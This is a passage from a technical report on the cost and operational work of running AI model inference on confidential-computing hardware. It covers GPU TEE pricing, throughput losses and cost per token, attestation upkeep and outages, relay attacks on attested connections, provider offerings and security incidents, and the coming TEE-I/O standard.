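| 234 GB of memory | $0.052 | $0.021 | $0.024 |
| Total per hour | $1.098 | $0.439 | $0.512 |

CloudOptimo's *a3 highgpu 1g vs a3 highgpu 8g* lists the ordinary machine in Iowa at $8,076 a month, or $11.06 an hour for a 730-hour month. The on-demand surcharge is therefore 9.9%.

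| Machine and terms | Ordinary | Confidential | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, East US 2, on demand | $6.98 | $6.98 | 0% |
| Azure, South Central US, on demand | $8.38 | $7.89 | −5.8% |
| Azure, East US (ordinary) and East US 2 (confidential), one year | $5.235 | $5.235 | 0% |
| Google Cloud, Iowa, on demand | $11.06 | $12.16 | +9.9% |

The surcharge can be a larger share of the spot price than of the on-demand price, because Google discounts the spot surcharge by 60% but the machines by 60% to 91%. If a spot machine cost $2.00 an hour, the $0.44 surcharge would add 22%. Google's price list has no entry for confidential mode on the G4 machine.

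The choice of cloud provider affects the price far more than the choice between a confidential and an ordinary instance. Azure's confidential H100 in East US 2 is 37% cheaper than Google's ordinary H100 in Iowa. The Azure H100 also has more memory and comes with more CPU cores.

### From hourly price to cost per token

An operator who sells or consumes tokens needs the hourly price in another form:

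cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Cost per token is a server's hourly price divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour when busy. If protection reduces throughput by a share *L* and the hourly price stays the same, the server produces (1 − *L*) times as many tokens for the same money, so each token costs 1 ÷ (1 − *L*) times as much.

| Throughput loss | Cost per token is multiplied by |
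|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 |
| 9% | 1.10 |
| 15% | 1.18 |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2.00 |

For small losses in throughput, the cost per token rises by about the same percentage as the throughput falls, but for large losses it rises much faster. If a server loses half its throughput, a second machine is needed to restore the original output, so the cost doubles.

A surcharge multiplies the result again. With a surcharge *s*, expressed as a share of the ordinary price, the full factor is:

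(1 + *s*) ÷ (1 − *L*)

Google's 9.9% surcharge therefore raises an operator's cost per token as much as a 9% throughput loss would. Software changes can reduce the throughput loss but not the surcharge. With a 3% loss, a confidential token would still cost about 13% more than an ordinary one on Google's H100, and 3% more on Azure in East US 2.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues, the Mozilla team, ran their tests on this Google machine in the Iowa region, so we can combine their throughput figures with the prices above. With the server fully loaded, Mistral 7B produced 1,459 tokens per second without protection and 1,239 with it.

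1. An ordinary machine produces 1,459 × 3,600, or about 5.25 million tokens an hour. At $11.06 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.11.
2. A confidential machine produces 1,239 × 3,600, or about 4.46 million. At the same hourly price, a million tokens would cost $2.48.
3. The surcharge raises the hourly price to $12.16, and the cost per million tokens to $2.73.

Protection makes each token 29% more expensive. Lost throughput causes about 60% of the increase, and the surcharge causes the rest. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which lost more throughput, gives $3.09 without protection and $4.12 with it, a 33% increase.

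The percentages are more useful than the dollar amounts, because 1,459 tokens per second is slow for a model this small. Yin and Wang got 3,497 tokens per second from an unprotected H200 with a model almost four times as large. A well-tuned server would have a much lower cost per token, and its percentage loss could differ. Wang and colleagues also ran their machines without Secure Boot, which checks that a machine starts only signed software. A production service would normally turn it on, but that should affect startup rather than the speed of a running model.

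Available measurements suggest a smaller increase on Azure. The ETH researchers measured losses of 4.4–7.5% there. With no surcharge, those losses make each token 5–8% more expensive, though a server with current software could lose more.

### Idle capacity

The worked example assumes that the server always runs at full capacity. Real services have quiet hours, and the operator pays for those too. Dividing the cost per token by the share of capacity in use accounts for them. At half capacity, the ordinary Mistral server costs $4.21 per million tokens instead of $2.11.

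Idle capacity also changes the cost of protection. If users need 729 tokens per second, half of what the ordinary server can deliver, one confidential server can still meet that demand, running at 59% of its capacity compared with 50% for the ordinary server. The operator's only extra expense is the surcharge, so a million tokens cost $4.63, 10% more than on the ordinary server. On Azure, the increase would be zero.

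Near full load, however, having to rent whole machines can make confidential inference much more expensive. If users need 90% of the ordinary server's capacity, about 1,313 tokens per second, one confidential machine is not enough. The operator has to rent a second, which raises the hourly bill from $11.06 to $24.32, or 2.2 times as much. Rounding up to whole machines hardly matters for a large service, where 118 confidential machines would replace 100 ordinary ones and the bill would rise by 30%.

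A small service with spare capacity may thus pay almost nothing extra for protection, while one with a slightly busier server may pay double because it needs a second server. The average throughput loss does not show this difference, so an operator should compare the expected peak load with the capacity of the protected server and count the whole machines needed.

Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines with one H100. Their gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% fall within that range. This reserve covers the throughput loss, so an operator who has already multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *L*) would count the loss twice by adding it. The usual spare capacity for busy periods is additional.

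### Why posted token prices are a poor guide

Most customers pay a service per million tokens rather than renting a GPU. For an open model, they can often choose between a host that offers attestation and several that don't. The difference between their prices reflects the cost of confidential computing, but also how many customers each host has, how it buys its hardware and how much profit it wants to make.

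The number of simultaneous users affects cost per token the most. A GPU serving many requests at once reads the model's weights once for all of them, so it produces more tokens in total. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of Nemotron on a protected B200, going from 16 requests to 64 raised total decode throughput about 2.3 times. A host with 16 users at a time would therefore pay more than twice as much per token as a host with 64, while protection reduced throughput by less than 3%.

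Idle hours widen the cost gap between attested and ordinary hosts. Using the Mistral figures again, a million tokens would cost $2.63 on an ordinary host that keeps its machines 80% busy and $6.81 on a smaller attested host that keeps them 40% busy. The attested host's cost is 2.6 times as high, but protection accounts for a factor of only 1.29. The other factor of two comes from its lower utilization.

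Purchase terms can add to this. Azure reduces the hourly price by 25% for a one-year commitment, but a new service with uncertain demand may not want to risk committing for that long. Hosts also add a margin, and a seller of attested inference can probably charge more because it has few direct competitors and its customers have strong reasons to buy, whereas ordinary hosts of popular open models compete mainly on price.

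Hosts may also sell different versions of a model under the same name. One may compress the weights to 4 bits while another keeps them at 16, or they may allow different prompt lengths. A cleaner comparison would use a single host that sells the same model with and without attestation, at the same precision and with similar traffic. Without such a comparison, the machine prices and throughput measurements above give a better estimate of what protection costs than prices from different hosts.

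### When a protected CPU is cheaper

A small model can run confidentially on a CPU, without a GPU. The ETH researchers also ran Llama 2 7B inside Intel TDX on a server CPU and compared the cost per million tokens with that of a confidential H100.

The researchers measured CPU throughput on their own Intel server, varying the number of cores. They calculated the cost from Google Cloud's spot prices for a machine of the same type with 128 GB of memory. Prompts and answers had 128 tokens each.

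- With small batches, the confidential GPU cost up to 100% more per token than the protected CPU.
- The CPU's advantage shrank as batches grew, and at a batch of 128 the costs were equal.
- Longer prompts removed the advantage much sooner. At a batch of 4, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% higher cost for the GPU into one 10% lower.

The GPU was much faster in every case, but with few requests, most of the arithmetic capacity the customer paid for sat unused. A larger batch or a longer prompt gives the GPU more arithmetic to do for each read of the weights. A CPU has little capacity to spare, so its cost per token stops falling sooner as batches or prompts grow.

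The number of cores also affected the cost per token. The rent for memory stays the same however many cores the customer takes, so memory makes up most of the cost of a machine with very few cores. Above about 32 cores, throughput hardly rose because the CPU was waiting for data from memory. The researchers also suggest an older Intel processor that costs almost half as much but is up to 40% slower. At exactly half the price and 60% of the speed, a token would cost about 17% less.

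These results depend heavily on prices. If the GPU's price halved and the CPU's stayed the same, the CPU's 100% advantage would disappear. Spot prices also change often and are a poor basis for a service that can't tolerate interruptions. Intel supported the research, but the researchers report the conditions in which its CPUs do worse.

The comparison also applies only to small models. On one CPU, Llama 2 7B took less time than the researchers' limit of 200 milliseconds per word, which is about normal reading speed. Llama 2 70B needed the memory of two CPUs and did not meet that limit. TDX reduced throughput by 12–24% on two CPUs, compared with 6–11% on one, partly because data moving between the CPUs must be encrypted.

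The CPU's speed depends on AMX, a set of Intel instructions for multiplying matrices, so the result doesn't apply to every confidential VM. The confidential VMs that Azure offers in 57 regions have AMD processors, which the researchers did not test. Microsoft released its Intel TDX machines with AMX in February 2026, in five regions. Google lists TDX on its C3 machines in 21 zones, compared with three for its confidential H100. A protected CPU may be cheaper and easier to rent for a company that runs a small model for a few users at a time, for example to sort incoming medical letters. Microsoft reports that some customers already run small and medium-sized models this way.

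## The work of running a confidential deployment

The prices above cover the machine but not the staff who keep it running. Nobody appears to have published how many staff hours a confidential deployment takes, how long one takes to set up, or what share of attestations fail. Vendors' guides, bug reports and one timed outage show what the work involves but don't provide enough data to estimate its cost.

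The amount of work depends on who owns the server. A company that uses Azure or Google leaves the host's firmware and hypervisor to the cloud provider. Wang and colleagues, for example, started their Google machine from a ready-made image that included NVIDIA's driver. A company with its own servers has to set up everything itself. Both must still decide which software to approve, check the attestation evidence and control the keys.

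### Matching the versions

Confidential mode works only if the firmware, host kernel, driver, guest system and verifier all support it. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 give these versions for a VM with one GPU:

| Component | H100 or H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware release | 1.8.0 | 1.2.0 |
| Host kernel, Intel TDX | Linux 6.12, modified by the vendor | Linux 6.12, modified by the vendor |
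| Host kernel, AMD | Linux 6.11 | Linux 6.11 |
| Guest system | Ubuntu 24.04 | Ubuntu 24.04 |
| GPU driver | 580.65.06 | 580.65.06 |
| GPU verifier | 2.5.0 or later | 2.6.0 or later |

Before installing any of this, staff must choose a suitable CPU and motherboard and change the BIOS settings. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* assigns these tasks to a separate role, the hardware administrator.

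Other combinations can work, such as the kernel 7.0.9 and newer driver that Asad and Grunseid used, but an operator who departs from the vendor's list has to test the combination. NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, which covers an early version of its confidential containers software, lists a single validated set and warns that nobody has evaluated any other.

Setup guides can give the wrong firmware version, and firmware mistakes can be hard to undo. Hailu's 21-page Lenovo guide to setting up Hopper servers needed a correction in March 2026 because it gave the wrong GPU firmware version for one release. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, release 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the system during boot in the eight-GPU Hopper mode, and a server on release 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. It is therefore safer to try new firmware on one server before installing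 it on the rest.

NVIDIA's operations guide adds several rules that ordinary GPU servers don't need:

- **Keep the driver loaded.** Normally, the driver shuts down the GPU's state when no program is using it. In confidential mode this destroys the encryption keys, and the GPU must reset and wipe itself before it can agree on new ones. A setting called persistence mode prevents this.
- **Check the host's memory.** A fault in older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the VMs, means that the host needs twice as much memory as it gives to VMs. Ubuntu includes the fix only from version 25.10.
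- **Match CUDA to the driver.** Ordinary servers can often run programs built for a newer CUDA release than the driver's own. Confidential mode doesn't support this, so a new version of the serving software can force a driver update as well.

### Keeping verification working

NVIDIA runs three online services that support GPU attestation. One checks the evidence, one supplies the reference values, and one reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. NVIDIA announced that all three would require an API key from August 15, 2025, which gives staff another credential to manage.

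Intel's Trust Authority service checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is down, Trust Authority issues no proof, even if the CPU has passed. During a long delay, the nonce, a random number that shows the evidence is fresh, can also expire, so the client must start again. Intel recommends building in retries and supplying an NVIDIA API key, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without one.

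An operator can run the GPU verifier locally, but Intel notes that the verifier still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. This makes attestation awkward for a data center that is cut off from the internet for security reasons.

The services may also lack reference values for some firmware, and without them a genuine GPU can't pass. In the NVIDIA forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer points to a report that the reference service had no file for one H200 firmware version. On the CPU side, a bug report on Red Hat's tracker describes a packaged AMD tool that failed every time it tried to verify a guest's attestation.

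The right response depends on why verification failed. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives this advice:

| Problem | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| No reference values for the driver or firmware | Change to a supported version |
| Expired certificate on the reference values | Update the driver or firmware |
| Expired or invalid certificate on the GPU | Replace the GPU |
| Measurements don't match | Reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again; if the check still fails, stop using it |
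| The VM can't collect the evidence | Reboot the VM |
| Persistent network error | Restore the connection, because the verifier gives up after its retries |

A measurement mismatch is the hardest attestation failure to interpret, because an attack, a wrong setting or a harmless repair can cause it. Some Hopper GPUs have faulty memory channels that NVIDIA permanently switched off during diagnostics. These GPUs work normally, but five driver versions didn't recognize the change and reported mismatched measurements. Upgrading to driver 550.127.05 fixed this. Before upgrading, an operator who followed the general advice on mismatches would have taken a working GPU out of service.

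Some attestation certificates also expire. In Intel's example of a successful B200 attestation, the certificate for the driver's reference values expires in December 2027 and the one for the firmware's in October 2027, although the GPU's own certificate has no practical end date. Unless NVIDIA renews the certificates for those versions, even an unchanged server will eventually fail attestation. NVIDIA can also revoke a driver or firmware version early, which makes it unusable, according to the Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

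### Releasing keys and approving updates

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of a reference design, specifies that a VM gets no key to the model's weights if its firmware, kernel image, disk image, launch policy, or number or type of virtual CPUs differs from the approved build. Adding CPU cores is routine on an ordinary VM, but under these rules it requires a new approval.

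Writing such a policy can be difficult when many programs share a machine. Confidential AI runs a modified version of Kubernetes in which the attestation covers a whole machine, including the software that starts containers, but not the containers themselves. Two programs on the same machine produce identical evidence, so either could request the other's secrets. The company had to create a separate identity for each program, and it could not get that identity from Kubernetes' central controller because the design treats the controller as a possible attacker. The containers that fetch secrets also start before the program that the broker is supposed to check.

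Every update to measured software changes its fingerprint, so the approval has to change too. An update would typically go like this:

1. Staff build a new VM image with the updated software, test it and record its measurements.
2. They add the new measurements to the list that the key broker and customers accept.
3. They restart the servers a few at a time. During this period, the list has to include both versions.
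4. They remove the old measurements. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old, vulnerable version and still obtain the key.

Customers who keep their own lists have to update them as well, and their requests will fail if they do so too late.

Security fixes below the VM add to this work. Researchers at Google found a flaw that could remove the protection from AMD's confidential VMs. AMD's fix required new microcode (the CPU's internal instructions) and, on some machines, new firmware for attestation. Operators also had to update the BIOS and reboot before a guest VM could verify the fix. A customer whose policy doesn't require that verification could continue to trust an unpatched machine.

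Some restarts are necessary even without an update. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes listed no way to replace encryption keys on a running B200 or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, the operator must shut down the VM and start it again to get new keys. If the supply of message numbers for a key runs out first, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA advises restarting the VM but doesn't say how often.

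### When attestation stops

A model that is already running can normally keep answering requests during an attestation outage, but new machines can't get their keys, and customers who insist on fresh proof can't get it. A server that crashes during the outage can't resume service until attestation is restored.

Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) documents one such outage, on a single production server. No VM on it could obtain an attestation for 201 minutes, and no new VM could start successfully. The time divides roughly as follows:

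| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| From the first error to a customer's complaint | 71 minutes |
| From the complaint to finding the failed service | 109 minutes |
| From restarting the service to confirming full recovery | 22 minutes |

The failed program was Intel's Quote Generation Service, which runs on the host and helps produce the signed report for the CPU. Restarting it solved the problem. Phala had no alarm for this service, so a customer noticed the failure first. An operator could catch such a failure sooner by requesting a real attestation every few minutes and raising an alarm if none arrives. A second verifier would not have helped because there was no evidence to verify.

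This single incident doesn't give an outage rate, and public records for NVIDIA's services are also limited. NVIDIA (2025) lists its three attestation services separately on its status page. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, a third-party log of that page, records 14 incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, totaling almost 71 hours. None was reported as affecting an attestation service. That is mildly encouraging, but the log can include only problems that NVIDIA chose to post.

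To keep the GPU from running before it is verified, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or a user sets a flag called the ready state. If someone clears the flag after attestation, the driver fails to load and staff must reset the whole VM. The flag guards against mistakes, but because a user can set it by hand, a customer can't treat it as proof that the GPU passed attestation.

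### Finding faults without the usual tools

When a GPU server becomes slow, engineers normally use a profiler to see how long each kernel and copy takes. Confidential mode blocks most of this profiling because detailed timings could reveal information about the protected data. Asad and Grunseid could start NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, but it automatically disabled GPU tracing. They could still trace calls from the VM to the driver, profile the CPU and measure total throughput. PyTorch's profiler, which Yin and Wang used on vLLM, still works but doesn't show what the driver is doing.

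A GPU in debugging mode fails attestation, so engineers who need more detail about a fault have to reproduce it on a separate machine with test data. A problem that depends on real users' requests may not appear there.

The unreliable CUDA timer can cause the autotuner to keep a slow version of a GPU function. The server then runs slower than it should without reporting an error, so operators should check that their software includes the more reliable clock that NVIDIA added. No published test isolates how much a bad choice slows the server.

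Power readings offer a rough clue when detailed timings are unavailable. A server that has lost its overlap draws less power than normal, while one with stale GPU state draws more. Asad and Grunseid found that after several CUDA contexts had run at once, a GPU could report 100% utilization and draw more power while producing less. This made a 2% loss look like 16% in their early run. They recommend rebooting between benchmark tests and don't present the problem as a limit on live services, but an operator who missed it could blame encryption for the inflated loss.

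A server can also run fast and appear healthy while its protection is incomplete. The Mozilla benchmark, for instance, ran without Secure Boot, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that its security configuration was complete. In production, staff need to test the approval policy itself, for example by starting a VM with a forbidden setting and confirming that it gets no key.

### The software that controls the switch

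On servers with several Blackwell GPUs, the host's staff must also manage Fabric Manager, which has to set up each NVLink partition before the VM starts. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that stale partition state caused memory-mapping errors inside the VM. Customers can't inspect the software that causes these errors, so they need help from the host's operator. Yin and Wang recommend checking link state before starting each VM. Even their single-GPU tests needed a special startup setting, because CUDA otherwise failed while checking for the NVLink connection.

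The tests also exposed a gap in attestation. A customer can verify the confidential VM and every GPU, and can see from inside the VM which GPUs are connected and whether the links are healthy. But the customer has to trust the host about which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it and where the switches will send data.

Yin and Wang don't demonstrate an attack. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so a dishonest host that changed the routes should still see only encrypted data, though it could interrupt the service. But even when every GPU passes attestation, the routing still depends on the host, and Yin and Wang argue that providers should disclose this. They propose running Fabric Manager in its own attested VM and signing the routing information. In the longer term, a standard such as TDISP could let the devices prove their own configuration. The gap doesn't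 affect single-GPU machines without NVLink.

### Protecting attested connections from relays

Connecting users to an attested server takes further engineering. Services often combine attestation with TLS, which is meant to ensure that the encrypted connection ends inside the verified machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found attacks in which a user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The team tested seven methods of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented these relay attacks. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

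An operator therefore can't simply add an attestation report to an existing TLS service. Three kinds of repair are under development:

- **Tie the report to the connection more tightly.** Gu and colleagues designed TLSLatch to do this without changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates, which should make it easier to add to an existing service.
- **Prove who owns the machine.** *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds evidence that the server belongs to an organization the user trusts to prevent physical attacks. This helps if an attacker has extracted secrets from a genuine chip elsewhere, but users then have to trust the organization as well as the chipmaker.
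- **Attest after the TLS handshake.** *TEE Anchor* expects this to stop relays too, though not physical attacks on the machine.

The proposals disagree about how much is already safe. *TEE Anchor* argues that a robust design can resist relays by including the server's certificate in the report, but that a random number alone is too weak. This view is more optimistic than the finding that all seven tested methods failed. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is developing a common design with the help of formal verification (mathematical checks of a protocol's security). Until the group finishes, providers have to choose a method themselves and be ready to replace both it and the software their customers use to check it.

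## Whether attestation can become the default

Attestation is the default for a service if an ordinary customer gets it without asking, paying extra or losing features. The app or programming library that sends the prompt must also check the evidence automatically, because few people will compare hashes by hand, and it must hold the prompt back if the check fails. A premium product for companies with special privacy needs doesn't meet this definition.

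### Who offered it in late 2026

According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta run protected AI processing in production, but only for particular features. Apple uses it for requests from its devices' built-in AI that are too large to process on the device. Google uses it for some features on Pixel phones, and Meta uses it for optional AI features in WhatsApp. None of them charges separately for the protection, and none appears to have published what it costs to run.

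Apple comes closest to making attestation the default, because its devices check the server before they send anything. But Apple runs the service on its own chips, so we can learn little from it about the cost of NVIDIA's confidential mode. Apple also controls the device, the server and the model, so it can change all three together, which a company that sells model access to thousands of outside developers can't do.

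The general-purpose interfaces, through which most developers and agents reach a model, were far behind:

| Company | Attested access to its main models | Who could get it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private Inference, in alpha testing | A small group of business customers | Not announced |
| Anthropic | No known offer | – | – |
| Google | No known offer through the standard Gemini interface | – | – |
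| Microsoft | No known offer for the chat models it hosts | – | – |
| Cohere | Model Vault | Companies that rent a dedicated deployment | Not known |

OpenAI has gone furthest of the first four. It introduced the plan at its developer conference on September 29, 2026, and chief executive Sam Altman announced the test on November 25. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that companies can register through a form and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. The employee leading the work called the test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone", so OpenAI may intend to make private inference the default eventually. The test does not cover consumer ChatGPT.

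Anthropic takes a different approach with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the system stores a company's data in the company's own cloud account, under its own keys, and sends automated safety alerts directly to the company. Anthropic charges nothing for it, and customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic. The system gives customers control over stored data, but it doesn't prove what software handles a prompt while the model is running.

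Google and Microsoft have each offered something narrower. Google sells a version of Gemini that companies can run in their own data centers with NVIDIA's confidential mode on. Microsoft began previewing confidential inference in 2024 with Whisper, a speech-to-text model.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing in September 2026 to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

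Smaller specialists sell attested inference as standard. Phala's *Private Inference* page lists seven providers behind one gateway, including Phala itself, Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Privatemode. Few customers use them. Miller estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5%, or 125 billion, of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass each day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Phala alone handled 40–75 billion a day until November 11, when OpenRouter disconnected it after a security incident.

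This share is a rough guide to demand. OpenRouter's customers can choose an attested provider for some open models, and hardly any do. But the specialists don't offer the closed models that many customers want, and their prices depend on many things besides protection. The figure also excludes traffic that customers send directly to a provider.

### The argument over cost

The companies that argue most strongly that cost is no longer an obstacle all sell the technology. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. In July 2026, an interview with Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, ran under a headline about deploying confidential computing with no performance impact (Le Monde Informatique's *Entretien Dion Harris, directeur HPC et IA pour l'industrie chez Nvidia*). The headline was exaggerated, since NVIDIA's own test of a large model found losses of up to 7.5%, but those losses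 were still small.

Asad and Grunseid argue that if a guarantee halves throughput, most operators will choose the throughput. They think a loss of 1–3% removes that conflict, and that the right software and settings can keep the loss that low.

Suppose a provider needs 100,000 GPUs to serve all its users without protection. If protection reduced throughput by 3%, the provider would need about 3,100 more GPUs to protect everyone. At 26%, the reduction Yin and Wang measured for one model on unmodified vLLM, it would need about 35,000 more. A provider might absorb the expense of 3,100 extra GPUs without raising prices, but needing 35,000 would probably lead it to charge extra or to limit protection to customers who ask for it.

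Which of these applies depends mostly on the serving software. Verma and Drean concede that the fixes undermine NVIDIA's "lift-and-shift" promise that customers can move existing programs into confidential mode unchanged. They expect later NVIDIA drivers to take over some of the work, which would spare developers from adapting each program. Until then, unpatched software is a serious obstacle for a small host that installs vLLM with its default settings, but much less of one for a large AI company, which tunes its own serving software anyway and can spread the engineering work over a huge number of requests.

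The shortage of confidential machines also affects small customers more. A startup that rents from Azure or Google can get only one confidential GPU per machine, whereas a large AI company can arrange whole data centers. Faisal reports that even OpenAI is still building up its confidential capacity for a wider release. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already support confidential computing, so much of that work may be preparing hosts, firmware and attestation services rather than buying different chips.

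Blocked networking, by contrast, matters most to large services that spread their work over several servers. Asad and Grunseid say that running prefill and decode on separate machines is harder to integrate in confidential mode. The biggest gap in the argument that cost no longer matters is that the published losses of a few percent all come from single servers, so they don't measure what a large provider would lose by protecting its normal multi-server setup.

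Confidential mode can also increase the energy used per token. Asad and Grunseid state correctly that it doesn't increase power draw, but throughput can fall by more than power does. In their test of Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang with 64 requests, power fell by 21% and throughput by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy. That increase would matter in a data center with limited power. With adapted software and a throughput loss of 1–3%, the extra energy would hardly matter.

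Upkeep doesn't grow in proportion to traffic. A large provider can run one team that approves software versions, monitors the verifiers and manages the keys for its whole fleet. A small provider has the same tasks but fewer customers to pay for them. Gateways like Phala's could help customers by returning every provider's evidence in the same format, so a client needs only one verifier. But customers then depend on the gateway's software too.

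### Features that protection makes slower

A default must also keep the features customers already have, and some of these slow down more than ordinary chat does. Many services let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. A company that wants its prompts protected probably wants its training data protected too.

Verma and Drean measured the loss on servers with eight GPUs:

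| Model and GPUs | Kind of fine-tuning | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 | Full | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | LoRA | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | Full | 21.0% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each step needs less arithmetic but much of the same coordination, so protection takes a larger share of the time. Asad and Grunseid found smaller losses on eight B200s. Their step times imply losses of about 10–12% in the better configurations and 19% for a dense model trained with 8-bit numbers. The two groups used different training software and models, so the gap between their results doesn't show which is typical.

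Tools that read a model's internal state while it runs can also reduce performance. Verma and Drean mention interpretability software that had to run without CUDA graphs. A provider that monitors its models in this way would need a method that works inside a graph, or would have to accept a larger performance loss.

Agents can also slow down more than ordinary chat when they make many calls with short answers. Attesting every model call by default still wouldn't cover the outside tools they use. But an agent is a program, so it can check attestation evidence before every session without bothering anyone.

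Providers also have to detect misuse, which they have usually done by keeping conversations and having staff examine suspicious ones. They can't do this if nobody at the company can read the prompts. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that misuse detection and privacy are compatible, because attested software can run safety checks on data that no employee sees.

OpenAI is testing a related system, Private Safety Processing, which keeps content in encrypted storage that the customer controls and reviews it automatically. A diagram in OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* shows that customers receive the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity unless the customer shares more. Attestation could let customers check this limit on access instead of relying on OpenAI's promise, provided that the attested software includes the safety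 system. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring among the things users still have to trust, along with the hardware manufacturer and outside network operators.

### What customers got for the price

An attested service is worth paying for only if the attestation rules out the attacks the customer fears. Miller describes three cases from November 2026 that show how a service can use genuine protected hardware and still expose its users. Miller has reviewed Venice, one of the three services, as a volunteer.

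In the first case, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

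At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but the software running on it was vulnerable. SGLang has a route for updating a model's weights that can execute incoming data as code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect this route, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach an administrative route and run malicious code. Attestation would not have revealed the problem, because the server was running exactly the software that NEAR AI had approved.

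Venice, which resells protected inference, had a weakness in its end-to-end encryption. The key used to encrypt the model's answer traveled in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's systems, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Miller doesn't report that anyone did so.

Reviewers had looked at much of this code. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, noted in August that the SGLang routes had no password but missed the two flaws that completed the attack. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the Venice weakness. Miller knows of only one professional audit in this group of services, a 2025 audit of dstack, the software that both Phala and NEAR AI build on.

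Proper audits would add to the price of attested inference, and nobody has published an estimate of how much. The cost doesn't depend on throughput, so faster hardware won't reduce it. This again favors large providers, which can pay for audits and bug bounties from much higher revenue. Because of the relay attacks the TU Dresden team found, a service may also have to redesign how it ties attestation evidence to a connection.

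None of this makes attested services worse than ordinary ones, where an administrator can read the prompts. But a customer who pays extra today may get less protection than the advertising suggests. If attestation became the default before auditing improved, many more people would rely on software that few experts had examined.

### How TEE-I/O would remove the bounce buffer

Most of the delay between CPU and GPU exists because the GPU can't read the confidential VM's private memory. TEE-I/O lets the VM admit the GPU to its protected area, so that the GPU can. The standard behind it, TDISP, works roughly as follows:

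1. Trusted firmware on the CPU side asks the GPU for its certificate and measurements, and the two sides agree on keys.
2. Hardware at each end of the PCIe link starts encrypting and authenticating the traffic. The CPU's cores no longer do this work.
3. The host assigns the GPU to the VM, and the GPU locks its settings. If the host tries to change them later, the GPU leaves its trusted state and stops giving access to the VM's data.
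4. The VM checks the GPU's evidence and the locked settings, and then accepts or rejects it.
5. If the VM accepts, the CPU allows the GPU to read and write the VM's private memory directly.

A prompt could then travel much as it does on an ordinary server. The GPU would fetch the tokens itself, with no encrypted copy in shared memory, and a request to copy a new token back would no longer have to block the scheduler. Pinned memory should become useful again. Asad and Grunseid point out that a network card that also supports the standard could exchange data directly with GPU memory inside the protected area. That would solve the networking problem that software can't fix today.

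The standard needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the operating system and the driver, and these are at different stages:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Linux | Version 6.19, from February 2026, added the first pieces: device authentication and link encryption on AMD hosts. In June, Verma and Drean still described kernel support as something to come. |
| Intel TDX Connect | This is Intel's host-side version. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that TDISP support was not yet shipping on their setup, a Xeon 6 server with B200s. |
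| AMD SEV-TIO | This is AMD's host-side version, which it introduced with its EPYC 9005 CPUs in 2024. |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA advertises the GPU as capable of TEE-I/O, but the published Blackwell benchmarks used the bounce buffer. |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | NVIDIA promises nearly unencrypted speed across 72 GPUs. It also supplies the CPU, so this system depends less on Intel and AMD. |

Nobody appears to have published a model-serving benchmark of an NVIDIA GPU using TEE-I/O, so any performance gain from it is a forecast. Verma and Drean expect the gap between protected and unprotected performance to "close substantially".

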